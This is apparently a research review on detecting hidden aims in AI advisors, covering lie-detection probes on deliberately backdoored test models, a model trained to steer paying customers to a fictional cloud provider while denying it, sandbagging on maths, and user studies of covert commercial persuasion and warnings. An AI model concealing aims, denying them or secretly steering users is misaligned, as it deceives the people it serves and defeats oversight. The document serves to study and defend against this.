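Researchers who plant an aim in a test model assume that the model knows about the aim and lies when it denies it. Cooney and colleagues question this assumption. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false. The three researchers surveyed seven families of open test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

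Before the training against confession, Sheshadri and colleagues' models often described their planted behaviours, which suggests some awareness of them. But Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from which AuditBench's models were built, also confesses to things that aren't true. It falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, including whether it had a hidden objective and whether it had a goal that it was not meant to disclose to users.

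Researchers put the same questions to a version of Llama with a planted aim, which was to exploit flaws in automatic scoring. Like the model without a planted aim, it said yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective", so neither question could distinguish the two models. The model with the planted aim also falsely claimed that it had a secret objective to take over the world.

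The rate of false confessions varies a great deal between models. On questions about four of the AuditBench behaviours, ordinary Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming, Llama 3.3 70B made three false confessions and a smaller Llama made six, while three models from Google and OpenAI made none. An executive who doesn't know how often her advisor's model falsely confesses can't tell how seriously to take a confession from it.

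Attempts to make a model more honest can also produce false confessions. In AuditBench, one tool shifted the test models' internal activity in a direction that researchers associate with honesty. The models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's success rate was 22.3% with the tool and 35.5% without it.

None of this proves that AuditBench's models were unaware of their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a confession only if the model named the actual behaviour, which is much harder to do by accident than saying yes. But the possibility that the models were unaware makes them a poor test of lie detectors, because when a detector doesn't flag a denial, the model may not have been lying.

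### Lie detectors that read a model's internal states

An activation probe is a small classifier that checks for signs of a lie in a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers record activations while the model makes statements they know to be honest or dishonest, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. They can then apply it to new statements.

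To test such probes, Cooney and colleagues built 13 test models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They discarded any response in which the reasoning text showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. One model reasoned that the user was a woman, tailored its advice to her, and denied knowing her sex when asked. The researchers then checked whether the belief also affected tasks unlike those in training. When they asked the model to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. On a set of such tasks, the models built on the newer Qwen applied the planted belief about the user's sex 78% of the time.

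The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. When models lied because a prompt told them to, two probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained test models, the probes' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65, and the classifier's fell to 0.50.

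A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did better, scoring 0.82 by reading both the conversation and the reasoning text. That comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning text revealed the model's belief. A model might also conceal an aim when writing its reasoning text, just as models often omit the real influences on an answer from their explanations. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

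Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, on seven of the same kinds of test model and one of their own. They trained their probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier. They then asked each test model about its own planted aim and about aims it didn't have. A model could falsely deny its planted aim in the same words it used to truthfully deny the others, so someone reading only the answers couldn't tell which denials were lies. The researchers therefore removed the reasoning text and had the probe read the activations.

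The table shows how often the probe scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial (chance would be 50%). It also shows the share of lies the probe caught when the researchers set it to flag at most 2% of honest denials.

| Planted behaviour | Lie scored higher | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider to enterprise customers | 99.7% | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 94% | 50% |
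| Gives Anthropic's researchers only praise | 91% | 42% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 91% | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 17% |
| Assumes that the user is a man | 83% | 25% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 81% | 48% |
| Underperforms on maths questions in English | 63% | 5% |

Although the first figure is between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, the second column shows that the median probe missed about 60% of lies. For self-promotion, one of the two behaviours most like favouring a supplier, the probe ranked lies above honest denials 90% of the time but caught only 17% of the lies. This gap arose because many of the lies scored higher than most honest denials but not higher than nearly all of them.

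The two papers' results differ less than their headline numbers do. Unlike the ranking measure, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold researchers set for calling something a lie. On the ranking measure, Cooney and colleagues' better probe scored 75%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scored 94% in a comparable test, where it read both the denial and the reasoning text. Part of the gap comes from the design of this second probe, which combines activations from several layers of the model and many positions in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the other differences, such as the training data. Both teams kept only lies in which the reasoning text showed the hidden aim, so neither result covers a model that lies without first writing about its aim.

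A much simpler method did about as well as the new probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probability it gave to admitting a lie with the probability it gave to denying one. This ranked lies above honest denials 91.3% of the time in the median model, versus 90.8% for the probe. So even when a model denies lying, the probabilities it gives to the two answers can help reveal the lie.

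The model that underperformed at maths was the hardest to catch, possibly because it didn't believe it had a hidden aim when the researchers asked about it in isolation. When they asked after it had answered a maths question badly, the probe's ranking score rose from 63% to 93%. Scores rose for all eight models when an example of the hidden behaviour came first. This is encouraging for real use, because an executive would normally ask about a hidden aim after the advisor had given its recommendation.

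### The model that steered only enterprise customers

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth test model to show that the same denial can be a lie to one customer and true to another. Its system prompt ended with a line identifying the user as an enterprise customer or a free one. The model had learned to steer enterprise customers who asked about graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. With free users, it had learned to behave like the original model. The system prompt never mentioned Bird Labs, so the aim was stored in the model itself.

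On new questions about the chips, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and to free users in 0 of 159 cases. It never steered its answers to other questions towards the company. When asked about a hidden aim, it denied having one in all 92 enterprise conversations and all 90 free ones that the researchers counted.

In one pair of conversations, a user asked the model whether it was supposed to work a company's name into its advice. With the enterprise line in place, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had this aim and needed to conceal it, then promised objective, unbiased advice in its answer. With the free line, its reasoning contained no reference to Bird Labs, and its answer was much the same. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free ones, which was no more than the share of honest answers it was allowed to flag.

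The probe detects whether the model is stating something it believes to be false. In a free conversation nothing activates the aim, so the model apparently has no contrary belief to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the "free-tier" persona may believe it has no hidden aim. The denial was true of what was shaping that conversation, although one could object that it is still false because the same model would steer the next enterprise customer. Cooney and colleagues' definition supports the probe's result, because it counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes it.

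The researchers deliberately built this model, so it shows that such an arrangement is possible but isn't evidence of how common it is. If the retailer's purchasing team tried the advisor on a free account, it could find no steering, an honest denial and a clean probe reading, while the chief executive got steered advice on the paid version. Tests done before buying an advisor therefore need to use the same account type, system prompt and kind of question as the real decision.

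### What a denial is worth

Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 5% chance that her advisor has a hidden aim, that 98% of advisors with such an aim deny it when asked, and that 5% of advisors without one falsely confess. These rates are invented, but they fit a model that conceals its aims well and sometimes confesses to one it doesn't have.

Among 10,000 such advisors, 500 have an aim, and 490 of them deny it. Of the 9,500 that have none, 9,025 deny it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an advisor has a hidden aim, given that it denies one, is

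490 / (490 + 9,025) ≈ 5.1%

The denial doesn't change her estimate. A confession would be misleading, because only 10 of the 485 advisors that confess have a hidden aim. At these rates, a bare yes should lower her estimate to about 2%, but a confession that named the supplier would be far stronger evidence of a hidden aim.

Better methods would move her estimate much further. The table keeps the 5% starting point. Its middle rows use rates of 97% and 1%, roughly what Li and colleagues achieved by retraining GPT-4.1, and its last rows use the median probe result from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

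| Evidence | Likely if there is an aim | Likely if there is none | Chance of an aim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model denies | 98% | 95% | 5% |
| Ordinary model confesses | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Retrained model denies | 3% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Retrained model confesses | 97% | 1% | 84% |
| Probe flags a denial | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| Probe passes a denial | 60% | 98% | 3% |

A flag from the probe would justify an investigation, but a pass would reassure her only a little. All these figures also hold only if the model can report its aim. If her 5% covered only tilts that the model doesn't represent as aims, a tilted advisor would be as likely as an untilted one to deny having a hidden aim, and neither retraining nor a probe would change her estimate.

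### Who can use these methods

A probe needs a model's activations. In a case study on lie detection, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) obtained them by replaying each conversation through the model that produced it. Anyone can do this with an open model on their own computers. A customer of a commercial model usually receives only its text, so the chief executive can't run a probe on her advisor or retrain it to be more candid. She also can't count on seeing the full reasoning text, which the judge needs, or the probabilities behind the advisor's answers.

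The developer has all of these. An operator that runs an open model itself has them too, but in the supplier case the operator may have something to hide. An independent auditor would need access to the model from the developer and the exact system prompt from the operator, because a single line in that prompt determined whether the Bird Labs model had an aim at all.

Even with full access, using probes takes considerable work. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each test model and warn that false alarms may be a challenge in real use. If an operator scanned 100,000 honest replies a day and wrongly flagged 2% of them, its staff would have to check 2,000 false alarms daily.

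## Whether people notice that an advisor is steering them

The chief executive will probably look for a hidden aim only if something in the conversation makes her suspicious. If one in five steered users becomes suspicious, even a question that always works would expose the aim in only a fifth of cases. She could ask about hidden aims every time, but she would learn almost nothing from a routine denial. Several research teams have therefore given people an AI with a planted aim and measured how many noticed.

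### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the software-supplier case. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books that participants saw to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others chatted with one of five leading language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the model searched the catalogue and recommended titles.

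Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books had been promoted. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored. Participants who perceived no bias scored zero.

| Set-up | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
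| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books about as often in a chat as on a search page, unless the model was instructed to persuade them. Those instructions nearly tripled the share who chose one, and the five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3% of the people the model tried to persuade reported any bias. Those who did identified the favoured books with an average accuracy of 80.1%, so overall accuracy was low mostly because the others never became suspicious.

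When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, the share of participants who reported bias fell to 14.6%. The model also became less persuasive, because its descriptions were less one-sided, but participants still chose sponsored books 18 percentage points more often than they did with the search page. An operator that wants to keep its customers' trust might accept the sales it loses by hiding its intent.

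The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels. That difference could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a true reduction of ten points. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions a few weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable. They suggest that people read the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the model's arguments.

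Much of the steering consisted of neglecting the alternatives. The persuading model wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it attached caveats to the unsponsored books far more often. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in the conversations where the model did this most. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that the chief executive might check how the advisor describes the logistics firm's rival. The praise for the firm may be accurate, while the description of the rival is biased by being short, dull and cautious.

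The people the model had persuaded also seemed about as satisfied with their choice as everyone else. When participants were offered a dollar in exchange for their book, both groups kept it about equally often. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship and repeated the offer, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good on average as the rest, whereas a retailer that bought the wrong logistics firm could lose far more.

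### How much depends on being asked

Salvi and colleagues asked people about bias, which prompted them to think about it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues collected only general feedback on the advisor. Their 233 participants discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with an AI, and some were assigned an AI with a hidden objective. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of the people assigned an AI with a hidden objective mentioned signs of influence, while 86.8% considered it helpful.

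Another version of the advisor had a list of psychological tactics as well as the hidden aim. More people noticed the steering (28.9%), but it was no more effective. With either version, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions, compared with 28% or 36% for a neutral advisor (the paper gives both figures). The groups were small, but the result suggests that an advisor with only a hidden aim can steer people as well as one that also has a list of tactics, and be harder to spot.

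People are more likely to suspect steering when asked about it directly. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping bot promoted one of two books, and 38.8% of participants failed to guess that it was steering them. Nearly everyone who guessed correctly also knew which book it favoured. But they too bought that book more often, so knowing about the steering didn't fully protect them.

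### When people know that one AI may be lying

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of the same name in which a player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as a hacked email account, already knowing that one of them may lie. The player can ask each agent a few questions and then has to shut one off. In 415 completed games, played in Italian over three days, players chose the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

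The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, and a simple rule based on such cues identified it 75.6% of the time. Players could compare it with an honest agent, which the chief executive can't do. She also couldn't rely on the same cues, because the deceptive agent wrote less in order to hide something, while the bookselling models wrote more about what they were promoting.

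Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, examined whether an outsider could detect a sales goal from the conversation alone. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions with two options each, recorded each model's recommendation, and then wrote a system prompt telling the model to sell the other option. In one case, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when told to sell the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

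All of the 15 models except GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Nine open models pushed it in 54.1% of replies when they had a sales goal and in 26.2% when they also had to hide the goal and write like a neutral advisor. Without a goal, they favoured the same option in 13.9% of replies, so a one-sided recommendation doesn't prove that an operator asked for it.

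Two people judged whether an operator's goal was behind the advisor's push in 50 cases from the hidden-goal test. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on open sales goals scored 58% on the same cases. Across the larger test, such classifiers ranked goal-driven replies from unfamiliar commercial models above ordinary ones 53% of the time, but 84% after training on several styles of instruction, including concealed goals. Software can therefore learn to detect hidden goals from examples of similar concealment, but an executive reading one polished memo has no such training.

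### Warnings during the conversation

A warning could take the place of the user's own suspicion. To test a warning, researchers need to know how far an advisor shifts people's beliefs without one. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden incentive (such as promoting risky investments), a benign one or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

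The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Almost none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137 with belief change. A chief executive who learns to recognise flattery or false urgency may therefore still misjudge how far the advisor has moved her. She could judge this better by ranking the two logistics firms in writing before the conversation and comparing that with her ranking afterwards, although good advice would change her ranking too.

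In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the harmful version of this advisor and added warnings. All 488 participants sent it seven to ten messages. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface, called DISARM, then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. When a participant clicked a reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and identified the hidden incentive it might serve.

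Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the advisor's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Warned participants also had less trust in the advisor's good intentions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. Part of the effect may come from how people filled in the scale, since someone who has just read that a chatbot is pushing a view may hesitate to report moving towards it.

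Before each reply, the advisor planned which tactic and incentive to use, and DISARM displayed that plan as a warning instead of relying on an independent detector. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of detection. They had tried a classifier that read only the conversation, but it agreed with human annotators little more than chance, and the humans agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction is therefore evidence of what warnings could do if someone already knew the hidden aim, but an operator that conceals a supplier's payments won't show the advisor's plan to the customer.

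*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test because its warnings come from a separate model that reads the conversation. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative turns, including flattery, favouritism towards a brand and unrequested topics. In some groups, when the separate model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and a message invited the user to reconsider.

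People who saw no warnings followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw warnings they could dismiss. Half of the unwarned group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, but only 13% of the warned group did. Making people write a response to each warning didn't help further, and their rate of 63.0% was not reliably different from either group's. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand produced rates of about 60%, also too close to the unwarned group's rate to establish an effect.

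The detector agreed with the script on about 80% of turns. On average, people who saw the dismissable warnings got about four false alarms over 28 replies, and the detector missed about one scripted manipulation. A warning system may therefore not need to be perfect to be useful. However, the researchers chose this detector because it was good at finding the scripted manipulations, and they gave it definitions of the same five types. A slight bias in a comparison of two logistics firms would probably be harder to detect than obvious flattery.

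Participants could also flag any message they considered manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted manipulations. The dismissable warnings changed people's choices but did not increase how often they flagged messages or their reported awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes. Low flagging alone is weak evidence for this, since someone who has just seen a warning has little reason to add a flag. The awareness ratings are stronger evidence, although with only 30 people per group the study could have missed a modest increase.

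A general warning may be much less useful than one about a particular reply. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but did not measurably reduce their belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The banner may have done less than DISARM's warnings because it never pointed to a specific sentence. But people may also find it harder to discount flattery about their own conduct than bad advice about investments.

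Accurate warnings are less useful when people have to decide whether to believe them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) concerns lie detection in general. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector's ratings scored 0.90 at separating lies from truthful statements. People who saw its verdicts and made their own judgments scored 0.76.

### What people say after a warning

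Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that the DISARM group sent, sometimes placing a message in more than one category:

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | 40.5% | Thanked the advisor or gave a short answer |
| Disputed the content | 28.4% | Asked for citations or gave a counter-example |
| Redirected the advisor | 24.0% | Asked for other options or refused a request |
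| Expressed doubt or unease | 7.0% | Said they weren't sure they believed it |
| Questioned its motives | 4.6% | Asked whether it was trying to manipulate them |

People disputed the advisor's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. The 4.6% figure somewhat understates how often they questioned its motives after being warned, because the total includes messages sent before the first warning. Excluding those messages, three per person, would raise the figure to about 7% at most, and only if every challenge to the advisor's motives came after the first warning.

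Users who resisted less tended to move further towards the advisor's goal (a correlation of 0.28), while those who expressed doubt or disputed the content tended to move less. Questioning the advisor's motives was not reliably linked to the direction of belief change (the correlation of −0.08 could be due to chance). Users who questioned the advisor's motives did tend to change their beliefs less in either direction, so they may have held their opinions more firmly.

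None of these correlations shows that a particular response protects people. Smith and colleagues point out that users who were already hard to persuade may have been more likely to argue. The advisor also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so an objection could have both expressed the user's doubts and reduced the pressure. Because so few people questioned the advisor's motives, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from doing so. A proper test would randomly assign some users to ask about motives and others to ask for evidence.

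### Whether executives would do better

No published experiment appears to have tested executives facing an advisor with a hidden aim. Most of the participants described here were members of the public, recruited online, making decisions about books, trips and everyday problems. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 were professionals working on a business case, but nobody had given the model a hidden aim.

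The percentages may not apply in a boardroom. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model with covert goals on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model's influence varied by country and by topic (finance, health or public policy). The number of manipulative tactics it used didn't consistently predict its success, so an advisor with a calm, professional tone could still be influential.

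Expertise should help in some ways. A chief executive who knows the logistics business might notice that the advisor left out an obvious rival. She can also have staff compare the firms independently, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look up the books elsewhere. And she has more reason to be careful, because a bad acquisition costs far more than a disappointing book. But she may be consulting the advisor because she knows retail better than logistics, in which case her experience will help least on the questions where she most relies on the advisor.

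Lack of time could cancel some of these advantages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. An executive with ten minutes before a board meeting faces a similar choice between accepting a ranking and re-examining it.

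An executive's confidence in herself might protect her from being steered, but confidence in the AI might make her easier to steer. In the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful options. In the Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative recommendations and reported less awareness of manipulation, although the researchers measured trust only afterwards. About a third of the executives in Charter's survey said they trusted AI more than their own judgment.

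Researchers could test executives directly by giving them an acquisition case and randomly assigning half of them an advisor that secretly favours a supplier. They would record each executive's ranking before and after the conversation, see who raised a concern unprompted, and only then ask whether the advisor seemed biased. They could also let some executives consult their staff, to test whether that help makes up for the lack of time.

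## Getting a second opinion from another model

A chief executive who might not notice her advisor steering her could put the same decision to another model. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some British business leaders already check one AI with another. In a survey by the research company GWI, published in November 2026, 81% of UK business leaders called AI an everyday tool. Some 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. Just under 40% reported internal rework as a result, 35% customer complaints and 26% financial losses.

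The 56% is a share of leaders, not of decisions, so it isn't an error rate for AI advice. It also doesn't show whether a second model would have caught the mistakes, which depends on what information that model is given and how often both models are wrong on the same question.

### Answering afresh or reviewing the first answer

The second model can answer the question without seeing the first answer, and the chief executive can compare the two. Or the second model can read the first advisor's memo and look for faults.

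A fresh answer is better than a review at exposing what the memo left out. If she asks a second model which regional logistics firm would suit her, it might name the rival that the advisor ranked lower, or raise a cost that isn't among the twenty assumptions. But if both models recommend the same firm, the fresh answer won't expose a mistake in the advisor's arithmetic. A reviewer can redo the arithmetic, but it starts from the advisor's list and conclusion.

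Starting from someone else's answer can distort a judgment, which psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes this experiment and tests for a similar effect in models by showing some of them an earlier score for the work they were grading. It concludes that earlier scores compromise a model's independence. A memo is probably a stronger anchor than a score alone because it also contains arguments.

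Reviewers can also find fault with sound work. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 786 of which Claude Haiku 5.5 had answered correctly. Two other models read each answer with its justification and then gave their own answers.

| Reviewer | Right when answering alone | Corrected, of 214 wrong answers | Spoiled, of 786 right answers | Right after review |
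|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two reviewers were equally good at answering the questions, but one improved the draft and the other, Haiku 4.5, made it worse. Haiku 4.5 even did worse with the draft than on its own, perhaps because a model asked to review something looks for faults that aren't there. The chief executive therefore can't choose a reviewer by its scores on ordinary tests. But if she treats its objections only as reasons to check the facts herself, a mistaken objection will take up some of her time without making her abandon a good decision.

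Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews of longer work. The 30 texts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, were pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new conversation, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 56.7%. That may be partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

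Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Fewer than three in ten of GPT-5.4's objections matched a planted error. Some of the others may have identified real errors that Song hadn't planted, but a user would have to check them all to find out. Reviewers from other developers also sometimes objected that a tool or feature didn't exist, possibly because their training data didn't cover it. A reviewer could likewise object to a true but recent fact about the logistics firm.

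### How many errors two models miss

When the chief executive compares two independent answers, she misses an error only if both models give the same wrong answer. The share of questions on which this happens is

undetected error rate = e × w × s

Here e is the first model's error rate, w is the chance that the second model is also wrong when the first is, and s is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If e is 10% and w is 40% (both invented) and s is 60% (from a measurement described below), the undetected error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 2.4%.

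If the second model also had a 10% error rate but its errors were independent of the first model's, w would be 10%. With three equally tempting wrong options, s would be one third, and the undetected error rate would be about 0.3%, roughly a seventh of the rate with shared errors.

A second opinion also raises a false alarm when the first model is right and the second is wrong. The table uses the same rates and an assumed score of 900 right answers out of 1,000 for each model.

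| Result | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 810 |
| Only the first wrong (caught) | 60 | 90 |
| Only the second wrong (false alarm) | 60 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different answers (caught) | 16 | 7 |
| Both wrong, same answer (missed) | 24 | 3 |

With shared errors, the models disagree on 136 questions, and the first model is wrong on 76 of them. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the facts, but not to switch to the second model's answer, which is wrong just as often. The models agree on the other 864 questions and are wrong on 24 of those, so the chance of an error is 2.8% when they agree, compared with 10% overall. That is a useful improvement, but someone who assumed independent errors would expect 0.4%.

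The wording of the question affects s. "Should I buy this company?" has only two answers, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. That puts s at 100% and raises the undetected error rate to 4%. If the chief executive also asks both models for a price, the main risks and the best alternative, they have more opportunities to disagree.

### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 60% for s. It compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

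Models' wrong answers can match even more often on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

None of these figures shows how often two models are both wrong, which is what w measures. Researchers usually report a correlation between errors instead, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that the models fail on exactly the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects the two. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, then

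chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have the error rate e, dividing by e gives w:

w = e + ρ(1 − e)

The invented 40% therefore corresponds to a correlation of one third when both models are wrong 10% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, and found stronger correlations among the most accurate ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the correlation between models from different families was 0.38 on a hard test and 0.46 on an easier mix. At a 10% error rate, these three correlations would put w at 29%, 44% and 51%. The 40% is thus plausible for test questions, although nobody seems to have measured it for business advice.

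Adding a third, fourth or ninth model helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

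k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The result never exceeds 1/ρ, about 2.6, no matter how many models one adds. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

Chen also gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17 (5.2%). No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those problems. The models may have given different wrong answers, though, and a user would then have seen that something was wrong. The 5.2% may also be too high, because a mistake in the answer key would look like a universal failure.

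A second model may add least on forecasts, which may account for eight of the advisor's twenty assumptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that range comes from other research with different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, if two models both expect fuel prices to stay flat, the chief executive has learned little more than she would from one.

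### Why models share errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods, so a common misconception in that text can end up in all of them. Some models are also built from other models or trained on their answers. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong option if they had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. Models from different companies may also be connected. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

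More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. On the 71-model test, having the same developer raised s by only about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after adjusting for how often accurate models agree simply because both are right. Errors were only slightly more alike on hard questions, which suggests that the trend does not arise mainly from good models failing together on the hardest ones. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among leading judges, which suggests that the pattern has continued.

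Shared sources can have the same effect as shared training. Bui and Mai examined 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand, for which a model had calculated the average error. They compared two ways of choosing the figure to publish, taking either the one the model had quoted or the one from its latest calculation. The two figures matched in 43 reports, which might have reassured a reader, but each method was right in only 8. Both relied on the same model's calculations, which could use the wrong statistic.

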